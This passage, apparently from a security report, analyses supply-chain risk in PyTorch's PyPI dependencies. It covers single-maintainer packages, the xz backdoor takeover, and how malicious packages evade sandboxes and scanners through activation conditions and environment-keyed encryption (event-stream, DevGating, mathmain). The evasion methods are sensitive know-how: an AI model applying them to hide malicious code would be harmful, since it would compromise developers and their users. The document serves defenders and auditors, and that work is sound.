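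Refusing source distributions keeps build tools off the user's machine, but the publisher still used build tools to make the wheel. A compromised compiler or build package on PyTorch's servers could alter every torch wheel without appearing in any user's inventory. An outsider can at best read the project's published build instructions, which may not exactly match the build machine's setup.

Wheels can also contain whole libraries written by other people. Developers who follow PyTorch's build instructions download a set of git submodules, which are copies of other projects' source code, and install a static version of Intel's mathematics library MKL. Static linking copies the library into torch's own binary file, so the wheel contains no separate file with the library's name. Neither MKL nor the submodules appear in torch's list of 14 dependencies. Pure Python code can also be bundled, as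 in setuptools, which includes copies of several other packages in a folder called `_vendor`.

Linux distributions prefer to package each library separately, so their dependency lists are a useful comparison. The torch 2.6.0 package from Debian (2026) declares dependencies on the compiled libraries protobuf, pthreadpool and OpenMPI, while PyPI's metadata for torch 2.15.0 lists none of them. Debian chooses its own build options, so PyTorch's wheel may not contain the same libraries, but an auditor can check by unpacking the wheel to look for shared libraries (files ending in `.so`, `.dll` or `.dylib`) and reading the list of submodules for that release in PyTorch's repository. Statically linked code is the hardest to confirm. Version strings in the binary sometimes identify it, but a publisher can remove them.

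Some programs download more code when they run. A model repository on Hugging Face can contain Python files as well as weights, and the transformers library will download and run them if the program sets `trust_remote_code=True`. PyTorch's `torch.hub.load` function can run code from a GitHub repository. None of this code is installed through pip, so it has no package name or version on PyPI. The owner of the model repository can change the files at any time, and the program will use the changed files unless it specifies a fixed revision.

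An auditor can search the project and its packages for both names, and look for an `auto_map` entry in a model's `config.json` file, which transformers uses to find the custom code. Both libraries keep downloaded code in cache folders in the user's home directory by default, so checking those folders after a normal training run will catch cases that the search missed, but not code that a program downloads and then deletes.

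### Software bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists software components in a standard, machine-readable format. The two common formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. An SBOM usually gives each component's name, version and supplier, and often its licence, cryptographic hash and dependencies. Tools can generate one from an installed environment, a container image or a list of requirements.

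SBOMs are most useful when someone announces an attack. A company with one for every deployed system could have searched them all for LiteLLM 1.82.8 in minutes. Without them, it would have had to inspect each machine, and it could not have checked any it had already deleted.

An SBOM lists only what the method that produced it can detect. A tool that reads `.dist-info` folders will list mpmath 1.3.0 but will miss MKL inside torch, the build tools, and any code from a model repository. PEP 770, a Python packaging standard, partly addresses the problem of bundled libraries by reserving a folder in each wheel where publishers can put an SBOM of the wheel's contents. Publishers don't have to use it, and an attacker is unlikely to list a hidden library there.

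A complete SBOM lists the components present, but an auditor would still have to find out whether their code is malicious, whether the program ever runs it, and who can publish the next version. An SBOM for the altered LiteLLM 1.107.0 would have looked much like the previous release's.

### How one package reaches thousands of others

Each package in an inventory also belongs to many other projects' inventories. In *PyPitfall*, Mahon, Hou and Yao (2025) measured how widely known vulnerabilities spread through these shared packages. They collected the names of 616,266 PyPI packages and used a pip-based tool to work out the dependencies of each one's latest version. This took about 17 days on four machines and succeeded for 378,573 packages. Many of the others failed because the researchers' Python version or operating system didn't meet their requirements.

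The packages had an average of 2.6 direct dependencies and 129.6 transitive ones, counting a package each time it appears in the same tree. The longest dependency chains had 22 and 23 levels, and the 23-level chain belonged to a set of packages built to solve Sudoku puzzles.

Mahon and colleagues then compared the version requirements with 67 known vulnerabilities. They called an exposure guaranteed if every version a requirement allowed was vulnerable, and potential if only some were. They found guaranteed exposures in 4,655 packages (about 1%) and potential exposures in 141,044 (about 37%).

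Most of the potential exposures in the larger number do no harm unless an old copy is already on the machine, because a new install normally gets the latest version, which is usually the repaired one. A single library for web requests, urllib3, accounted for 71% of the potential exposures. Although the paper's method combines all the requirements on a package, the program that produced the results checked each requirement separately, so it could report a potential exposure that another package's requirement had ruled out.

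The study also found that guaranteed exposures were 4.1 levels deep on average and potential exposures 6.2, while the average dependency tree was 2.3 levels deep. It suggests that vulnerable packages may tend to sit lower in the tree, but the difference could come entirely from how the averages were calculated. The first two figures are averages over dependency paths and the third is an average over packages, so large, deep trees count for more in the first two because they contain far more paths.

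Mahon and colleagues did not study malicious code, but loose version requirements would help it spread. Urllib3 appears in the dependency trees of more than 100,000 packages, mostly with loose requirements. A malicious urllib3 release could reach new installs of most of these packages within hours. Projects that use transformers have commonly had urllib3 in their dependency trees too.

### Packages that depend on PyTorch

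The counts so far cover the packages that torch needs. *Characterizing Deep Learning Package Supply Chains in PyPI* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2023) instead counts the packages that require torch, either directly or through other packages. It found 3,278 in a copy of PyPI's metadata from November 2021. That was before the boom in language models, and the number today is surely much higher.

Dependencies in this network were concentrated in a few packages. Only 13% of the 3,278 packages had others that depended on them, while 943 packages depended on torchvision, PyTorch's image library. When Gao and colleagues removed torch from the network, 38% of the packages had no remaining links. The rest formed 100 clusters, and 43 of these, each built on one or more root packages, contained 93% of the clustered packages. Gao and colleagues recommended prioritizing such root packages for security measures.

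They also found 201 packages that had once required torch, directly or through another package, but no longer did. Developers explained the decision for 44 of these packages, and their most common reasons were to simplify the package and to make the install smaller. Some developers had moved torch into an optional extra. Transformers also lists torch as an optional extra, so counting only required dependencies leaves out one of the best-known libraries used with PyTorch.

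A malicious release endangers people who install the package directly or through something that depends on it. A malicious release of mpmath within sympy's version limit would reach everyone who newly installed torch, whatever they used it for. The torchtriton attack had the same reach among users of the nightly builds. Torch does not depend on lightning, so the malicious releases of lightning could reach only people who installed lightning or something that needed it, but they were just as dangerous to those people. An audit of torch's own dependencies would have missed the lightning releases, so the inventory has to start from everything the project installs.

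## Finding the packages that depend on one person

An inventory lists the packages a project installs but not who can change them. An auditor also needs to know how many people an attacker would have to rob, deceive or recruit to get a malicious version of each package released, and for many packages that number is one.

### Publishing rights, commits and approvals

"Single-maintainer" can mean that only one account can publish the package, that one person writes nearly all the code, or that only one person can approve changes. A package may meet only some of these definitions. For example, fifty people may contribute code to a package that only one account can publish.

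Each project's PyPI page lists the accounts with publishing rights under "Maintainers", but this list can be incomplete. Many projects now use trusted publishing, in which PyPI accepts releases from a named automated workflow in the project's repository instead of asking for a stored token. Anyone who can edit or start that workflow may be able to publish, even without a PyPI account. A project can also list only one maintainer because of how it was first set up. A user who set up trusted publishing for a new project used to become its owner (PyPI, 2025). Organisations, PyPI's shared accounts for teams and companies, can now set it up themselves.

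Commits are easier to count, because the repository's history records the author of each change. This command, run in a copy of the repository, ranks authors by their commits over the past year:

```
git shortlog -sn --since="1 year ago" HEAD
```

Approval is the hardest of the three to check from outside because GitHub doesn't publish the list of people who can write to a repository. Zimmermann (2020), in *A first look at an emerging model of community organizations*, instead used the list of people to whom a project can assign issues, which also includes some who can't write to the repository. An auditor can read recent pull requests to see who merged them and whether anyone else reviewed them first. Releases may have a separate check. PyPI (2023) strongly recommended that projects tie trusted publishing to a protected GitHub environment, which can require chosen maintainers to approve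 each release.

Counts of maintainers can differ widely, even for the same package. In 2024 Ecosyste.ms, a service that collects data on open-source packages, listed one maintainer for mpmath, the arithmetic library that torch installs through sympy. Its 2025 record lists four maintainers based on activity in the issue tracker, two of them recently active, and 68 people who have contributed code. The original author, Fredrik Johansson, made 48% of all commits, so an auditor who looked only at the full history would think the work was shared. In the year to July 2025, however, Sergey Kirpichev made 168 of the 187 commits, or 90%.

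Other public information about mpmath is also misleading. A GitHub organisation owns the repository, which suggests a team. The PyPI page names Johansson as main author, but Kirpichev (2026) announced the latest major release in *mpmath 1.4.0*. The same page shows that version 1.4.1 was uploaded with twine, the standard upload tool, without trusted publishing. At least one token can therefore release mpmath, and it could be stolen.

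Index metadata can undercount the people who maintain a package. It omits maintainers who review code, sort bug reports or train newcomers, according to an article in PyCoder's Weekly, a Python newsletter. It can also present a group as one person. *I Know What You Imported Last Summer* (Bagmar, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2021) found that the email address with the most PyPI packages, 5,331, was the support address of the Odoo community, a group of business-software developers.

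### How common single-maintainer packages are

In a 2025 post on his blog, Open Source Security, the security executive Josh Bressers tried to count the projects that have only one maintainer. Of the 11.8 million projects that Ecosyste.ms tracked, about 7 million had one maintainer and 4 million had an unknown number. Among projects with a known number, about 90% had one. Most of these projects probably have few users, so Bressers also looked at the roughly 13,000 npm packages with more than a million downloads a month, and about half had one maintainer. He found similar patterns on other indexes, but the post gives no separate figure for PyPI.

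These figures count accounts with publishing rights, so they don't show who wrote or reviewed the code. They also don't show how many packages each person maintains. About 900,000 people maintained the more than 4 million single-maintainer packages on npm, so stealing one person's password could expose several packages at once.

To study packages that other people rely on, Zimmermann took packages from several indexes, kept those that at least two active projects with different owners used directly, and left out very small ones. Of the remaining 50,000 or so, 18% had only one contributor in their whole history. A third belonged to organisations with at least two public members. Of the packages outside such organisations, only 33% had two or more people who could be assigned issues, which implies that about 45% of all the packages studied had a single maintainer. Zimmermann thinks his method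 is more likely to overcount maintainers than to undercount them, because someone who can be assigned an issue may not have the access needed to publish.

Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner (2026) found a similar share of single-maintainer packages among the most important packages on PyPI. In *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities*, they gave each package a maintenance score from 0 to 10, based on its activity over 90 days. They then simulated raising or lowering each score and multiplied the change by the number of packages that depended on that package, directly or indirectly. Of 718,750 packages, 730 accounted for about 80% of the total effect, and 311 of those 730 (42.6%) had a single maintainer.

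The model describes what happens when maintenance improves or declines, so the 80% is not a share of attack risk. But the number of dependents also matters in an attack, so the 730 packages would make a reasonable list of targets. The maintainer count is rougher. Tsakpinis and colleagues counted one maintainer for any repository owned by a personal account, even if several people worked on it. For repositories owned by an organisation, they counted the organisation's members, so a package like mpmath could look well staffed while one person did 90% of the work.

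Bagmar and colleagues measured maintainer reach, the number of packages that someone with control of a maintainer's account could affect, including packages that depend on the maintainer's own. In 2019 the average was 338. They also found that the top 10,000 packages relied on 49 maintainers, which appears to be an average per package, not a total. They point out that an attacker needs only one of those maintainers' accounts.

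I would treat the 338 only as a sign of scale. Shared addresses such as Odoo's raise the average, as does one security researcher who had registered 1,090 packages, many under misspelled names so that attackers couldn't use them. PyPI has also more than tripled in size since 2019.

Unpaid maintainers often work alone. In a Tidelift survey of 437 maintainers, 61% of the unpaid ones worked alone, and 60% of all respondents had quit or considered quitting (Gooding, 2024, *The Unpaid Backbone of Open Source*). Tidelift pays people to maintain packages, so it has a commercial interest in these results. Still, a tired maintainer who wants to stop is a good target for an attacker who offers to help.

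### The xz backdoor

The best-documented example is xz Utils, a set of compression tools for Linux. Lasse Collin had maintained it since 2009, largely alone and without pay. On 29 October 2021 a newcomer using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless patch. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the next two and a half years from emails and code changes.

Jia Tan kept sending useful patches. In April 2022 someone named Jigar Kumar began complaining on the mailing list that the project was too slow to accept them, although Collin had already accepted four. In May someone named Dennis Ens asked whether the Java version of xz still had a maintainer. Collin apologised for the delays. He later explained that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do, and reminded the list that xz was an unpaid hobby project. Ens sympathised and suggested that Collin pass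 the project on. Many of the email addresses used to pressure Collin appear nowhere else on the internet, so the attacker probably invented these people.

The pressure worked, and by the end of June Collin was describing Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer. By the end of December, Jia Tan could merge changes directly, and built a release for the first time in March 2023.

Most of Jia Tan's work during this period was legitimate. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, classified every line that Jia Tan changed and found more documentation and translation than code. Such changes attract little scrutiny but build up a record of regular activity. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's code, answered users' questions and changed the contact for bug reports to an address that Jia Tan controlled. Only eight commits, all in 2024, were malicious. Przymus and Durieux conclude that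 it would have been very hard to tell Jia Tan from an enthusiastic volunteer.

In February 2024 Jia Tan hid the backdoor's machine code in two files that looked like test data. A compression library normally has many unreadable test files, so nobody examined these two closely. Jia Tan left the script that extracted the code out of the public repository and put it only in the release archives, which Linux distributions use to build their packages.

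Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, found that the script added the backdoor only on 64-bit x86 Linux, with the GNU compiler and linker, and during the build of a Debian or RPM package. A developer who compiled the same release by hand would have got a library without the backdoor, and Freund thought the package-build condition was probably meant to hinder investigators.

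The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, the program that most Linux servers use for remote logins. OpenSSH doesn't use xz, but Debian, Fedora and some other distributions patch it to notify systemd, which starts a machine's services, when it is ready. The patch loads a systemd library, which in turn loaded liblzma, the compression library from xz. The backdoor could therefore run inside the login server even though OpenSSH's developers had never chosen xz as a dependency.

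The malicious code then checked its environment again and stayed inactive unless the program was the SSH server at its usual location, a language setting was present, and the settings for a terminal and certain debugging tools were absent. It also looked for some debuggers. A server that systemd starts normally meets these conditions, but one that an investigator starts from a terminal usually doesn't. When Freund first started the server by hand, the symptoms disappeared.

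If all the checks passed, the backdoor replaced a function that verifies signatures during login. Anyone with the attacker's private key could then run commands on the machine without logging in. The backdoor gave nobody else access, so ordinary tests of the login system would have passed.

Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the xz backdoor by chance. He noticed that SSH logins on a test system were using a lot of processor time, and that a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He had also seen unexplained errors from a memory-checking tool. He first suspected Debian's copy of xz, then traced the problem to the original releases and reported it on 28 March 2024, 33 days after the first malicious release. Logins were slow because the backdoor searched the program's memory inefficiently. If the search had been faster, he might never have noticed the problem with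 the logins.

By then the backdoor was in test versions of Debian and Fedora, but most stable systems didn't have it. Przymus and Durieux know of no case of anyone using it. In *xz backdoor*, Collin (Larhzu on GitHub, 2024) reports that Jia Tan never had access to the project's main website or original repository server. Being able to build and sign releases was enough to distribute the backdoor. Collin published clean versions on 29 May, and a long-term contributor has since become the second maintainer.

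*S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) reports that participants at an industry meeting blamed the xz attack on the project having only one main maintainer. That explains why the pressure on Collin was so effective. But an auditor who counted maintainers in February 2024 would have found two, because the attacker had become the second.

### Four routes to a malicious release

An attacker can steal a maintainer's account or token, as happened in several of the 2026 attacks on team-run projects. The maintainer does nothing wrong and may not know about the release when it appears.

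Gaining control of a project through a handover takes an attacker longer but looks legitimate. Xz is the clearest case, and event-stream's author also gave publishing rights for that npm package to a volunteer who misused them. A change of maintainer is a good reason to read the next few releases closely, although most handovers are honest and many packages would be abandoned without them.

Somebody could also use threats, blackmail or a legal order to force a maintainer to publish malicious code. No well-known package attack has been traced to coercion, so this route remains hypothetical, but it still affects how people judge maintainers. In 2025 The Register, a technology news site, reported that the US Defense Department relied on a utility by a Russian developer. Bressers objected that the developer's country was irrelevant, since a state planting a backdoor would hardly use an account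 that led back to it. He considered an overworked, underfunded maintainer the bigger risk. His argument is persuasive about planned deception but less so about coercion, which targets people who already publish under their real names. Still, an auditor can't measure the risk of coercion from a maintainer's nationality, and the same technical limits on a package would help wherever the maintainer lives.

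Finally, maintainers can decide to do harm themselves. In March 2022 the maintainer of node-ipc, another npm package, added code that overwrote files on computers that appeared to be in Russia or Belarus. The attack involved no stolen password or false identity, so stronger login security would not have prevented it.

Most open-source projects have one maintainer, and nearly all of those maintainers have never harmed a user, so having only one is not evidence of bad faith. David Wheeler of the Linux Foundation, whom Gooding quotes, considers such projects a higher risk but not necessarily badly run. A maintainer can add a colleague only if somebody else is willing to do the work. Nothing in mpmath's record suggests wrongdoing by Kirpichev, who has kept maintaining a library that millions of people install.

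### Whether more maintainers would help

Adding maintainers also gives attackers more accounts to steal. If an attacker has a 1% chance of stealing any particular account in a given year, the yearly risk rises from 1% for a package with one publishing account to 4.9% (1 − 0.99⁵) for a package that any of five accounts can publish alone. By this measure the single-maintainer package is safer, and the 2026 attacks on company projects are consistent with this objection to adding maintainers.

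If a release needs approval from two of the five, the attacker has to steal at least two accounts, and the risk falls to about 0.1%. This assumes that the thefts are independent and that no single account can switch off the rule. The October attack on LiteLLM showed that neither assumption is safe.

The calculation also covers only theft. If a maintainer is dishonest or coerced, colleagues may notice a strange change even if they have no publishing rights. A project is therefore better protected when several people read the changes, few accounts can publish, and each release needs a second approval.

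Auditors should be careful about asking a lone volunteer to add a second reviewer. The people who pressed Collin were also demanding another maintainer. Gooding reports that after the xz attack, 37% of the maintainers in Tidelift's survey trusted their co-maintainers less or felt a need to check their work more carefully. A company that wants a second reviewer for a package can offer a named employee's time or pay for somebody the maintainer already knows.

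### Ranking the packages in a tree

An auditor with 70 packages can't investigate them all equally. A simple rule is to score each package from 1 to 3 on three questions, multiply the three scores, and start with the packages that have the highest totals.

- **Reach within the tree:** Would a new release get onto the project's machines? Score 3 if every new install would take it, 2 if only some machines would, and 1 if an exact version pin would keep it out.
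- **Ease of changing the package:** Score 3 if one account can publish and one person does nearly all the work, 2 if one account can publish but several active people might notice, and 1 if a second person has to approve each release. If the answer is unknown, score 3 until someone has checked.
- **Access at run time:** Score 3 if the package's code runs whenever the program imports the framework, 2 if it runs only with certain features, and 1 if it runs only on machines with no valuable data or keys.

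Multiplying makes sense because a malicious release that never reaches the project does no harm there, however easy it was to publish. The scores only set the order of the work, so a score of 18 doesn't mean a package is three times as dangerous as one with a score of 6.

The third question needs a test. On an isolated machine, this command lists the Python modules that load when a program imports torch:

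```
python -X importtime -c "import torch"
```

Applied to five packages from a CUDA install of torch 2.15.0, with no lockfile, the rule gives this order:

| Package | Reach | Ease of change | Access at run time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mpmath | 3: sympy's limit would admit a version 1.3.1 | 3: one person made 90% of a year's commits | 2: loads with sympy | 18 |
| filelock | 3: no version limit | 3: provisional | 2: mainly used by torch's compiler | 18 |
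| markupsafe | 3: no upper limit | 3: provisional | 2: loads with jinja2 | 18 |
| sympy | 3: no upper limit | 2: several active developers | 2: mainly used by torch's compiler | 12 |
| cuda-toolkit | 1: torch pins an exact version | 2: Nvidia, a company with many staff | 3: its libraries load with torch | 6 |

The run-time scores reflect how recent versions of torch use these packages, so the auditor should confirm them for the installed version. The scores for filelock and markupsafe are provisional because a GitHub organisation owns each repository and, as mpmath shows, that reveals little about how many people maintain a package. The auditor should next run the commit count above on both packages and check who published their recent releases. If several people are active on each, both scores drop to 12 and mpmath alone has the highest score.

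Ranking the packages by GitHub stars would have produced a different order. Mpmath has only about 1,000 stars, and few people who install torch would recognise its name. Yet it is in the top 0.1% of PyPI packages by downloads, according to Ecosyste.ms, mostly because other packages install it as a dependency.

The run-time access score is the least reliable of the three, because a malicious release could add a startup hook. An auditor worried about that can give every package a 3 for run-time access, which leaves mpmath, filelock and markupsafe ranked above sympy and cuda-toolkit.

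Reach is the only score a project can change by itself. With a lockfile, all five packages score 1 for reach. The ranking then shows which packages to read first when somebody updates the lockfile.

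## How malicious code decides whether to activate

An activation condition can defeat part of an auditor's examination of the ranked packages, and which part depends on what the condition tests.

### What activation conditions test

Most activation conditions test one of six things:

| What the code tests | What the attacker gains | Audit method it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | The payload causes no errors on machines where it can't work | A trial run on a different system |
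| Identity of the machine | Nobody but the intended victim can notice the payload running | A trial run on any other machine |
| Date | More people install the release before it does any harm | A trial run before that date |
| Build or production setting | The payload avoids the machines that the team monitors most closely | Tests in the other setting |
| Presence of another package | The payload runs only in real projects, or in one particular project | Tests of each package on its own |
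| Signs of a sandbox | Automated scanners record harmless behaviour | A trial run in an ordinary sandbox |

Operating-system tests are the simplest, and attackers often don't intend them to hide anything. A program that steals files from Windows folders would only produce errors on Linux. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) analysed 174 malicious packages from npm, PyPI and RubyGems, the index for Ruby, and found that 53% would work on any operating system. Some of the others checked the system's name, while others just used files or programs that only one system has. An auditor can overlook this second kind because the payload contains no explicit test and just fails on other systems.

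Malicious code can identify a machine by its name, network, files or stored keys. Sophos' *Poisoned Python and PHP packages purloin passwords for AWS access* describes an altered Python package that checked the environment variables for an Amazon access key, so it targeted any machine with a key to steal, whoever owned it. The attacker had left the package's version number unchanged, but a researcher noticed the update, and a comparison of the old and new files showed the added lines.

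Malicious code with a date condition, which activates only after a set date, can stay inactive through a cool-down period, the number of days a team waits after a release is published before installing it. None of the published accounts of the eight attacks on machine-learning packages mentions a date condition. But waiting also gives researchers more time to read the release and get it removed.

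Malicious code can check where it is running in order to target either developers' computers or production systems. iMasters' *SleeperGem* (2026) reports on three malicious RubyGems packages that checked about thirty environment variables before doing anything else, and stopped if the variables showed that they were running in a CI job. The attackers were targeting developers' own computers, so a team that tested its dependencies only in CI would have missed the malicious behavior. An older RubyGems package, paranoid2, checked whether the application was in production mode, which a developer's own tests would not normally use.

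Some malicious packages activate only when another package is present. Ohm and colleagues describe load-from-cwd-or-npm, an npm package that checked the dependency tree for another package and tried to break that package. Testing such code without its target installed would not reveal the malicious behavior, however long the test ran.

Some malicious code checks for signs of a sandbox before running its payload. Two packages in Ohm's collection, jqeury on npm and active-support on RubyGems, looked up a website's address before downloading their payload. They stopped if the lookup returned nothing or returned 0.0.0.0, an address that leads nowhere. A sandbox without internet access can produce either result, so disconnecting the sandbox for safety may also keep the payload from running. Durabletask's processor count and the xz backdoor's search for debuggers were probably also meant to detect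 analysis.

### Plain tests and environment-keyed payloads

An attacker can write any of these conditions as a plain test that runs the payload when the condition is met. Anyone reading the code can then see both the condition and the payload without running it on a machine that meets the condition. For example, the code that Aikido published from durabletask checks for Linux, downloads a file and suppresses any error. A trial run on a Mac would have shown nothing, but anyone who opened the file could have seen what the code did on Linux.

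Encryption makes little difference if the package also contains the key. StepSecurity analysed malware from a 2026 campaign called Hades. The malware's code contained sixteen encrypted payloads and a separate key for each, so an analyst could decrypt them without knowing anything about the victims.

An environment-keyed payload is harder to read because its decryption key isn't in the package. The code computes the key from its environment, so it can't decrypt the payload on the wrong machine. *Environmental Key Generation towards Clueless Agents* (Riordan and Schneier, 1998) proposed the technique for programs that have to run on other people's computers. In one of the paper's examples, an inventor wants to search a patent database for a smoke detector with a snooze alarm without revealing the idea to the database's owner.

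The technique relies on a one-way function, which turns any text into a number that nobody can feasibly turn back into the text. In one of the paper's versions, the program carries only M and the encrypted payload:

```
M = H(H(N))        K = H(N)
```

N is something the program observes, such as a computer's name, H is a one-way function, and K is the key. The program applies H twice to each name it finds and compares the result with M, a value stored in the program. If they match, applying H once to that name gives K. Someone who reads M in the code can't work backwards to the key or the name.

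Suppose an attacker used this method to aim a malicious release of tickbar, leaf-sorter's progress-bar package, at one training server. An auditor reading tickbar could see that it collected machine names, hashed them and tried to decrypt a block of data. That would be reason enough to reject a progress-bar package. But the auditor couldn't tell from the code which server the attacker was targeting or what the payload would do.

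Riordan and Schneier foresaw this use. They describe a "directed virus" that looks up the names of the machines on its network and tries each one as a key. The virus would find a working key only inside the target company.

The secrecy depends on how hard N is to guess. An analyst can try likely values, and some conditions have few of them. Ten years contain only about 3,650 days, so a key computed from the date alone would give almost no protection. Riordan and Schneier therefore add a server that holds a secret and releases a different value as each date arrives. The program has to keep asking the server for the current value, so a defender can look for that network traffic. Riordan and Schneier acknowledge that the server's operator could also help an investigator recover the key.

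Another limit of environment-keyed payloads is that anyone with both the program and the right environment can eventually read the entire payload. A public scanning service rarely has a victim's environment, but the victim's own auditor might.

### event-stream

In 2018 attackers used an environment-keyed payload against Copay, a Bitcoin wallet. They reached it through event-stream, an npm package for handling streams of data. The package averaged about two million downloads a week, according to *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* by Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues. Its original developer had handed it to a volunteer, who on 9 September released version 3.3.6, which added a dependency on a small package called flatmap-stream.

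npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) explains what version 0.1.1 of flatmap-stream did. It read encrypted data from a file that looked like test data, the same hiding place that the xz attacker used six years later. For the key, it took the short description of the project that was using it, which npm automatically places in an environment variable. Copay's description decrypted the data into working code. With any other project's description the decryption failed and the payload did not run.

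When a Copay developer ran one of the scripts that build a release, the decrypted code unlocked a second block of data and wrote the result into a file belonging to another of Copay's dependencies. The script then packed the altered file into the app, so the final payload ran on customers' devices. It checked the balance of each account and stole the private keys only if the account held more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash.

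These conditions kept the payload away from nearly everyone who could have reported it. Snyk's *A post mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* says users downloaded flatmap-stream millions of times and ran it many millions more. Those runs did not show what the package would do in Copay's build. Copay first said it had released no affected versions, but later confirmed that versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 contained the malicious code.

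npm removed both packages on 26 November, the day its security team learned of the attack and 78 days after event-stream gained the new dependency. CNCF TAG Security's *The event-stream vulnerability* puts the vulnerable version's time in public at almost two months. It also points out that npm didn't require a published package to match the code in its public repository. An auditor who compared the two could have found the extra code without knowing the key. The key itself was not very secret either, since Copay's description was public and an analyst could try the descriptions of known packages.

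### PyPI packages aimed at particular Macs

The attacker behind a group of PyPI packages in 2024 chose a key that was much harder to guess. The first package, reallydonothing, appeared on 9 May and was described in its README as only for testing. Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious PyPI packages targeting highly specific MacOS machines* (2024) lists four more from between 20 and 23 May: jupyter-calendar-extension, calendar-extender, ReportGenPub and Auto-Scrubber. Each consisted of a single `setup.py` file that ran its malicious code during installation.

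The code searched two shared folders on Macs for files whose paths fit a loose pattern. It combined each of these paths with a fixed word, hashed the result and compared the hash with a value stored in the package. On nearly every machine no hash matched, and the installation finished without doing harm.

If a path matched, the code hashed it again with other fixed words. It used one of the new hashes to recover the address of a program to download, with separate addresses for Macs with Intel and Apple processors, and another to decrypt the downloaded program. Because each hash used a different word, the value stored for the comparison did not reveal the address or the decryption key.

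Datadog's researchers could therefore explain almost all of the code but could not identify its intended victims. They had no server address to block and no second program to study. They thought the secret file might belong to particular software or be a marker left by an earlier infection. Different packages searched for different paths, so the attacker may have been targeting several groups.

The packages could be detected even though the key was hidden. Datadog's scanner, GuardDog, flagged reallydonothing because it had an empty description, contained only one Python file, replaced the normal install command and ran operating-system commands. A more careful attacker could have avoided the first two signs by putting the same code inside a useful library with a proper description, but the other two would have remained.

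Most of the packages also created an empty marker file after a successful infection, which a defender could search for. The last two in the series, ReportGenPub and Auto-Scrubber, did not create one.

### DevGating

A campaign that began on 25 September 2026, which the security company Island named DevGating, used a condition that many more machines would meet. The Hacker News' *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (2026) reports that Island found eight malicious packages, released in four pairs. The first three pairs were webreader and pafer, resion and pafex, and colook and basic-crypt. The latest pair, mailreader and confext, was still new in early December.

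Mailreader is a library for reading email, and a reviewer who tried it would find that it works. Its `default.config` file is really a pickle file, which Python uses to save objects. Opening a pickle can run code, and many older machine-learning models use the same format. The code that opens `default.config` is in a separate package, confext, which the attacker published from a different PyPI account.

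A scanner that examines the packages separately finds that mailreader makes what looks like a routine request to load settings and that confext loads whatever settings file it receives. Removing one package from PyPI also leaves the other available to pair with a new package.

Even with both packages installed, the payload stays encrypted until the program has loaded requests, a popular web library. Loading requests also loads smaller modules, and the malware derives its decryption key from the name of one of them. An automated scanner that imports only mailreader never loads that module. A developer's program may well import requests before mailreader, in which case the payload runs. A test that imports them in the opposite order can therefore miss it. The earlier package colook checked for a different module, so a test designed around one pair could miss another.

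Once active, the malware adds a `.pth` startup hook, which remains after the user uninstalls the packages. On Linux it then fetches code from a public data-storage site and runs it without saving it to disk. The attacker can replace that code at any time. One of the earlier package pairs delivered a program for controlling the victim's computer remotely.

Attackers used Copay's description and the secret Mac file to pick out particular victims. DevGating's condition mostly distinguishes a real project from a scanner, and the attacker apparently wanted as many developers as possible. Such a broad condition makes the key weak, because the modules that load with `requests` are the same for everyone who installs the same version. An analyst who suspected the method could soon try them all.

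Island's researchers accept that attackers had keyed payloads to a victim's environment before, but they had not seen a documented case in which the key came from "the victim's own loaded Python dependencies". The event-stream attack does not contradict this claim as worded, because it was a JavaScript attack and its key was the description of the project at the top of the dependency tree. DevGating uses the name of a module loaded elsewhere in the same program.

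The broader idea of deriving a key from the other software in the victim's project is eight years old, though. Both attacks used it, so a scanner that tested the package alone had the wrong key. An auditor who had learned from event-stream to test packages inside the real project would have had a good chance of triggering DevGating too.

Ohm's collection also includes a partial precedent for splitting the attack between two packages. In 2019 an attacker published python3-dateutil on PyPI. The package contained no malicious code but depended on jeilyfish, which did. Reading jeilyfish alone was enough to find the whole attack, whereas finding a whole DevGating attack requires reading both packages.

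### A key taken from the user's data

Eight days before DevGating began, SafeDep, another security company, started examining an npm package whose key didn't come from the machine or its software. SafeDep's *Why Does an npm Math Library Need an Encrypted Loader?* (2026) describes the package, mathmain, which is a copy of the popular mathematics library mathjs. The attacker added one call to the function that solves systems of equations. After calculating the correct answer, the function passed a matrix from the calculation to what appeared to be a routine check of data types.

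That check used the contents of the matrix as a password. If the password was right, the code decrypted and ran a program that let the attacker control the computer through a public chat service and a blockchain network. With any other matrix, the user got the correct answer, so tests that compared mathmain's results with those of mathjs would have passed.

SafeDep's first attempts to find the password failed, but the researchers eventually decrypted the payload. They also found the same loader in two more packages and confirmed that it was missing from the source code on GitHub. An auditor can copy a training machine's settings and packages into a sandbox but can't try every possible matrix. The attacker, in turn, must find a way to get the right matrix into the victim's program.

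### How common activation conditions are

Ohm and colleagues found that 41% of the 174 malicious packages they studied checked a condition before continuing. Nearly half of the npm packages did so, while most of the PyPI and RubyGems packages ran unconditionally. Only flatmap-stream used encryption to hide its malicious functions.

These figures describe attacks from November 2015 to November 2019, and only 28 of the packages came from PyPI. The researchers identified 469 malicious packages but could obtain the code for only 174. Many of those were near-copies, and 90% belonged to groups that shared code or depended on one another. The largest group had 36 members. If all 36 used the same condition, a single campaign would account for about half of the conditional packages. The 41% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of attackers who used conditions.

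A more recent figure comes from the study that labelled harmful statements in 370 malicious PyPI packages. Ryan and colleagues classified 70 of 2,962 malicious indicators, or 2.4%, as a "conditional payload trigger". This is a share of pieces of code, so it does not show how many packages have conditions. The average package had eight indicators, and one had 47. If a package had one operating-system test and seven other indicators, the test would make up 12.5% of its indicators, even though the whole package depended on it.

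At most 19% of the 370 packages had a condition, because some packages may have contained several of the 70 instances.

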